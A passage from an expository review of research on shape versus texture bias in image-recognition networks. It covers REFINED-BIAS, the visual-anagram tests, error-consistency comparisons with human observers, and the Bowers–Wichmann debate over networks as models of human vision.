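Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the cue-conflict images called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberry and cheetah. Each image contains only one cue. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object, away from its edges. People found these much easier to recognize than the cue-conflict images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

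The new score uses the position of the correct category in the network's full ranking:

shape sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of shape images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct category for image i. If a network ranks the correct category first, second and tenth on three shape images, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3, or 0.53. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images, so ranks of first, fourth and fifth give 0.48. Kim and colleagues define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, which here is 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.48), or 52%.

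For the standard ResNet-50 they report a texture preference of 0.49, against 0.77 on the old images. (The sensitivities in their own tables work out at 0.50.) The separate sensitivities are more informative than this ratio, as four versions of ResNet-50 show:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias on the old images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
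| Modern, with strong augmentation | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Stylized and ordinary photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias on the old score, but it is the worst of the four at recognising objects from their contours. The network with modern training is the best at this, although its shape bias is slightly lower than the standard network's.

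Kim and colleagues also explain why studies disagree about whether shape bias correlates with accuracy on ordinary photographs. On the old images, the answer depends on which networks a study compares. Among 32 ResNet-50s with different training, the more accurate networks have a stronger texture bias, as Gavrikov and Keuper had found, but the reverse is true among networks with similar training and different architectures.

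The choice of networks probably accounts for much of this. Twelve of the 32 ResNet-50s had adversarial training, which tends to raise shape bias and lower accuracy. The architectures include BagNets, which have a shape bias of 5% to 7% and are among the least accurate. On the new images, higher shape preference correlates with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50s, accuracy also rises with both sensitivities, so the more accurate networks tend to be better at using each cue.

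REFINED-BIAS never makes shape and texture compete, so what Kim and colleagues call preference is a ratio of two sensitivities, and it cannot predict which cue a network would follow in a conflict. For example, people named 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images correctly. Putting those accuracies into the same formula gives a shape preference of 53%, close to ResNet-50's 50%, although people overwhelmingly choose shape on cue-conflict images. The ratio also depends on how hard each set of images is, since the two sets show different categories.

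The results also depend on the choice of categories. Kim and colleagues checked that their test showed more shape preference after training methods they expected to promote shape, and no change after adversarial training. Their test passed this check, but Burgert and colleagues' suppression measure did not. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive categories, however, their own test no longer showed the expected differences either. For augmentation designed to promote shape, the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large by chance, rose from 0.018 to 0.919. They had deliberately chosen categories with clear shapes or textures, and the results may not carry over to objects that have neither.

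### Recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts

White contours still contain plenty of local shape, so a network could do well on Kim and colleagues' shape images without using the whole outline. Doshi and colleagues designed a test in which local detail doesn't help. They used visual anagrams, in which the same 16 square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

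The images come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the model computes one correction that makes the current image look more like a wolf and another that makes a rearranged copy look more like an elephant. The program puts the second correction back into the original order, combines it with the first and applies the result. After many steps, the image looks like a wolf in its original arrangement and an elephant when rearranged.

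The test has 72 pairs of images covering nine kinds of animal. A network scores a point only if it identifies both images in a pair. A network that relies only on the pieces has the same evidence for both images, so it can identify at most one correctly. Guessing would succeed on (1/9)², or about 1.2%, of pairs.

New contours appear where the pieces meet, and a network might recognise the animals from these alone. But BagNets, which use only small squares of the image, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so such local clues are of little use. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, well above chance but far below the best networks, which scored almost as well as people. The human participants saw each image for 750 milliseconds and, as in 2019, answered by clicking on icons.

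Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts this ability poorly. A vision transformer trained on category labels had an ImageNet accuracy of 76.4% and an anagram score of 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match pictures with text, had a similar ImageNet accuracy of 75.0% but an anagram score of 77.8%. Shape bias doesn't predict the ability reliably either. Its correlation with the anagram score was 0.64 across the 86 networks, and both stylized training and adversarial training raised shape bias with little or no effect on the anagram score. Lu and colleagues similarly found that stylized training helped only a little with outlines hidden in scenes.

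Burgert and colleagues' experiment and the anagrams together also show why dependence on global shape and sensitivity to it need separate tests. People retained 97% of their accuracy when the 3×3 shuffling broke up global shape, so they hardly depend on it to recognise ordinary photographs, but they can use it very well when nothing else distinguishes two animals. The standard ResNet-50 retained 83% after the same shuffling and mostly fails on the anagrams.

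To find the source of the difference, Doshi and colleagues tested DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61.1%. The score dropped sharply when they restricted each patch in a middle layer to information from its near neighbours, but hardly changed when they blocked the near neighbours and left the distant patches. Cutting off distant patches had less effect in the transformer trained on category labels.

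Anagram scores correlated more strongly with networks' performance on noisy images (0.81) than shape bias did (0.62). This revives the idea that using shape makes networks robust, provided that shape means global shape and not what shape bias measures. But the highest scorers were also trained on far more images than ImageNet provides, which could improve both abilities independently. The anagrams are also painting-like pictures of nine animals, all made by one image generator, and networks trained only on photographs may do worse on that style. Some of ResNet-50's failures could be due to the style rather than an inability to use global shape.

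## Disputes over comparing networks with human vision

The Tübingen group's first main claim was that people recognise distorted objects much more reliably than networks do. The group had already revised this claim because of results from networks trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

### The group's revision of its own claim

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of images. Twelve sets used the distortions from the 2018 study, and the other five were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized photographs and the cue-conflict images. The experiments totaled 85,120 trials. In 2018 different people had seen different images, so the group could compare overall accuracy but not answers to individual images. In the 2021 study everyone who worked on a set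 saw the same images.

Twenty-four of the networks were standard CNNs trained on ImageNet. The rest departed from that recipe in their training objective, their architecture or the number of training images, which went up to 940 million. These are seven of the 52:

| Network | Training images | Accuracy across the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
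| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The amount of training data affected accuracy most. The large vision transformer did better than people on average, and Noisy Student, which learned from labels another network had generated, did much better. The 2018 claim therefore still holds for standard CNNs trained on ImageNet, but not for the best networks of 2021.

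People saw the images for the same short time as in 2019, and might have done better with longer. It is also hard to know which distortions are new to a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP was unlikely to have been trained on cue-conflict images, but likely to have been trained on many greyscale and low-contrast ones.

The last column of the table shows what did not close. Error consistency measures how far two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

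error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers "agree" on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a network is right on 80% of images and a person on 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so the expected agreement is 74%. If they actually agree on 80%, their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A score of 0 means the two agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they make their mistakes on exactly the same images.

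Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, had introduced this measure for comparing networks with people. They reasoned that two systems with the same strategy must find the same images difficult, although shared difficulty does not prove a shared strategy. Sixteen ImageNet-trained CNNs agreed with one another more than people did, but their consistency with people was close to zero on cue-conflict images and line drawings. CORnet-S, a recurrent network that its makers had called the best current model of the primate visual system, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50.

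By 2021 some networks, CLIP most of all, made mistakes more like people's. But this similarity did not rise with accuracy. Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet, yet its error consistency with people was practically the same.

The overall averages combine two patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, people were still more accurate than the networks, and more accurate networks made mistakes more like people's. On the other twelve sets, where networks had overtaken people, more accurate networks did not make more human-like mistakes.

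Training data also seemed to influence which mistakes a network made more than architecture did. On sketches, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 with VGG-16, a different architecture trained on the same photographs, but only 0.44 with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. On silhouettes, the two figures were almost equal (0.71 and 0.67). Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same data pick up the same shortcuts.

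The group had less success in explaining CLIP's robustness. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with labels supplied by CLIP did not make it more robust, and CLIP's own training method worked poorly with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer. CLIP's robustness seems to require both its training method and the transformer architecture.

### How reliable the comparisons are

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured how much error consistency scores depend on the particular images in the experiment. Brendel and Wichmann were among the authors, but Bethge and Geirhos were not. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann had given some confidence intervals in 2020, but later comparisons often reported single values. Klein and colleagues resampled the 2021 trials with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the scores each time.

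The gap between people and networks remained, but the ranking of the networks was less certain because each network's 95% interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The difference between the second- and third-highest scores in 2021, 0.252 and 0.243, therefore means very little. In simulations with 400 trials, the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer.

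They also show that unequal accuracies limit how high error consistency can be. If one observer is right on 80% of images and the other on 90%, it cannot exceed 0.62, even if the less accurate observer also misses every image the better one misses. With accuracies of 70% and 95%, the maximum is 0.22. A network can therefore look less human-like simply because it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

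This could account for part of the split in the 2021 results. When a network is less accurate than people, improving its accuracy narrows the gap and raises the ceiling on its score, but when it is already more accurate, further improvement widens the gap and lowers the ceiling. Noisy Student's low score is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the network uses a strategy unlike people's.

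Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), with Bethge as a joint senior author, showed in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that unequal test conditions can also mislead. They re-examined an earlier finding that people's recognition drops sharply when a small, barely recognisable piece of a picture shrinks slightly further. The share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71, while the drop for computer models was 0.14. But the earlier researchers had used people to find the critical pieces. When Funke and colleagues used a BagNet to find them instead, the BagNet's drop was 0.99.

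In another case, they trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. It reached 99.95% accuracy but fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, so the high accuracy did not show that it had learned what a closed outline is. A BagNet, which uses only small patches of an image, still reached nearly 90% on the original task because short line ends revealed which outlines were open. Funke and colleagues advise researchers to match the test conditions, try new kinds of image, and not assume that a network that succeeds at a task does it the way humans do.

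### Larger networks and networks that take instructions

Scale also changed the texture-bias result. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, including Geirhos, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for one version of its network, against 96% for people. That version had trained on four billion images before a final stage of training on ImageNet. Versions that took images at other resolutions had the highest accuracy on distorted images and the highest error consistency with people of any network up to then.

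The 87% does not show that the network recognizes whole shapes the way humans do, because there are doubts about what a high score on the cue-conflict images means.

Vision-language models, which join an image-processing network to a language model, allow a different test because a user can tell them what to look for. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, again including Geirhos, gave such models the cue-conflict images and a lettered list of the 16 categories. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, and the average hardly changed when the researchers asked for short descriptions instead.

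Rewording the question could move the model's shape bias as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on how often the model named one of the two categories. Models were often easier to push towards texture than towards shape. People had shown the opposite tendency in the 2019 control with texture instructions.

Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that adding language itself makes a model favour shape more, but their comparison of 11 models with the image-processing networks inside them gives this little support. The models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 percentage points below that of their image-processing networks to 7.4 points above it. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Most of the shape bias seems to come from the image-processing part. The models tested were from the generation of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, so the exact figures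 may not hold for 2026 models.

### The case against prediction as evidence

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), by the University of Bristol psychologist Bowers with Malhotra and colleagues, made a much broader criticism. It went online in December 2022 and appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints long articles together with commentaries and a response. It mainly disputes the claim, which it quotes from several other research groups, that deep neural networks are the best current models of human vision.

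Supporters of that claim point out that networks predict people's answers and brain cell activity better than other models do. Bowers and colleagues reply that a network can predict well using the wrong features. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, but it works differently. In ordinary photographs shape and texture are correlated, so a network that uses texture may predict the responses of a brain that uses shape.

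They cite an experiment by members of their own group. The researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, in positions that indicated each photograph's category, and trained a network that learned to classify the images by the patches. They then compared which images the network and the visual cortex of macaque monkeys represented as similar. With suitably chosen positions, this network matched the monkeys as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The researchers chose the positions to produce this match, so the experiment shows that a high similarity score can mislead, but not how often it does.

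Bowers and colleagues therefore want controlled experiments, which change one property of an image and measure the effect. Much of the Tübingen work does this, and Bowers and colleagues cite it as evidence against networks as models of human vision. Adults identify line drawings as fast as colour photographs, and infants recognise them at first sight, so a good model of human vision should rely on shape. The 2019 cue-conflict results are leading evidence that most networks do not. They also cite the error-consistency results, where consistency with people on edge drawings was only 0.17 for the ten networks at the top of Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour.

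Their complaint about the 2021 data concerns how Brain-Score uses them. They credit Geirhos and colleagues with varying the images systematically to test hypotheses, but Brain-Score averages over the conditions, which hides the effect of each change. The average also hides the contrast between the five sets where people did better than the networks and the other twelve.

They rely on a 2018 study by Nicholas Baker and colleagues for the point about local shape. Networks in that study could recognise some black silhouettes, so they did use shape. But making the outlines jagged, which disrupts local contours and leaves the overall form intact, impaired their recognition more than rearranging the silhouette's parts did. The reverse was true for people. Burgert and colleagues' later shuffling experiments fit this account of networks.

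Bowers and colleagues also dispute that people and networks differ in shape bias because of their training, a view they attribute to Hermann, Chen and Kornblith. In an experiment by Malhotra and others, people and networks learned new categories that they could identify either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People used the shape, but networks used the other feature, even after training meant to give them a shape bias or when the researchers froze 49 of a ResNet-50's 50 layers.

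This is good evidence that a shape bias learned on one set of images need not carry over to another. It does not rule out training as the cause, because training a network to ignore texture does not necessarily train it to ignore colour or position. The result with frozen layers also fits Hermann and colleagues' finding about unused information in hidden layers.

Bowers and colleagues also challenge a study by Funke and colleagues, which found that a ResNet-50 could learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. Earlier work had suggested that networks without feedback could not do this. Bowers and colleagues object that the test images closely resembled the training images, and that networks failed when Guillermo Puebla and Bowers used test images less similar to the training set. Funke and colleagues had warned that their result might not extend to other images.

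### The reply and the rejoinder

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos replied in one of the commentaries, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023). Kornblith had co-written the 2020 study of texture bias with Hermann and Chen. Bethge did not sign the reply, so it is not a statement by the whole Tübingen group. The three concede that some of the "best models" claims were exaggerated, that networks rely too much on local features, and that adversarial images, which researchers design to fool networks, expose a real difference from people.

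The reply's main argument is that such failures are "a snapshot in time". Networks used to handle distorted images badly, make quite different mistakes from people and favour texture, but some newer ones had improved in all three respects. The 2021 data support this for distorted images, and Bowers and colleagues had themselves noted that larger networks did better. The newer networks' mistakes had also become more like people's, but only modestly. For texture, the reply cites the 22-billion-parameter network's score on the cue-conflict images. Better support came two years later from the visual anagrams, on which the best networks did almost as well as people.

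Progress on some failures does not guarantee progress on the rest, and Wichmann and colleagues say they do not know whether networks will be sufficient. In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues call the belief that current networks are the most promising way forward a "faith-based prophecy".

Two other commentaries bear on whether scale will help. Hermann and other colleagues argued for new training objectives and tasks, while Linsley and Serre (2023) made the argument stated in their title, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms*. According to Bowers and colleagues' response, both commentaries note that the networks that recognise objects most accurately have recently been doing worse on Brain-Score.

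If so, networks are becoming less like the brain on that measure as they become more accurate, even though the largest ones are behaving more like people on the Tübingen tests. But if a high Brain-Score can come from the wrong features, a falling score is also hard to interpret.

Several commentators, including Hermann and colleagues, read the target article as a call to abandon networks. Bowers and colleagues deny this, and the article supports their denial. It criticises current networks, but one of the four approaches it recommends is to keep working with them while changing their architecture, training and objectives to explain more psychological findings.

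The disagreement over image-computable models, which take images as input and produce a response, is more fundamental. Wichmann and colleagues consider such models essential because a model that can process any picture makes predictions about any picture, so it is easier to prove wrong. They add that for many of the tasks on which networks fail, no successful image-computable model exists, so it is unfair to single out networks.

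Bowers and colleagues call the ability to recognise photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry" for a model of vision. Their example is JIM, a 1992 model that recognises simple line drawings and explains why people are so sensitive to the relations between an object's parts. This is a fair defence of JIM as an explanation of one aspect of vision, but JIM cannot be tested on photographs, so it cannot be shown to recognise objects in general better than networks do. The two sides want models for different purposes, and more data will not settle which purpose should come first.

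The two groups are closer on prediction and explanation than their exchange suggests. Wichmann and colleagues want both, since "an explanation without prediction cannot be trusted". Bowers and colleagues took this to imply that controlled experiments do not test predictions. But according to a footnote in the reply, successful models must predict the results of hypothesis-driven experiments as well as observational data.

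The reply agrees that machine-learning researchers tend to pursue benchmark scores without trying to understand them, but it does not otherwise address the patch experiment or the wider problem of confounded features. Bowers and colleagues were surprised that so few commentators discussed this problem. It remains their strongest point against Brain-Score, but it is a much weaker objection to the Tübingen experiments that separate shape from texture.
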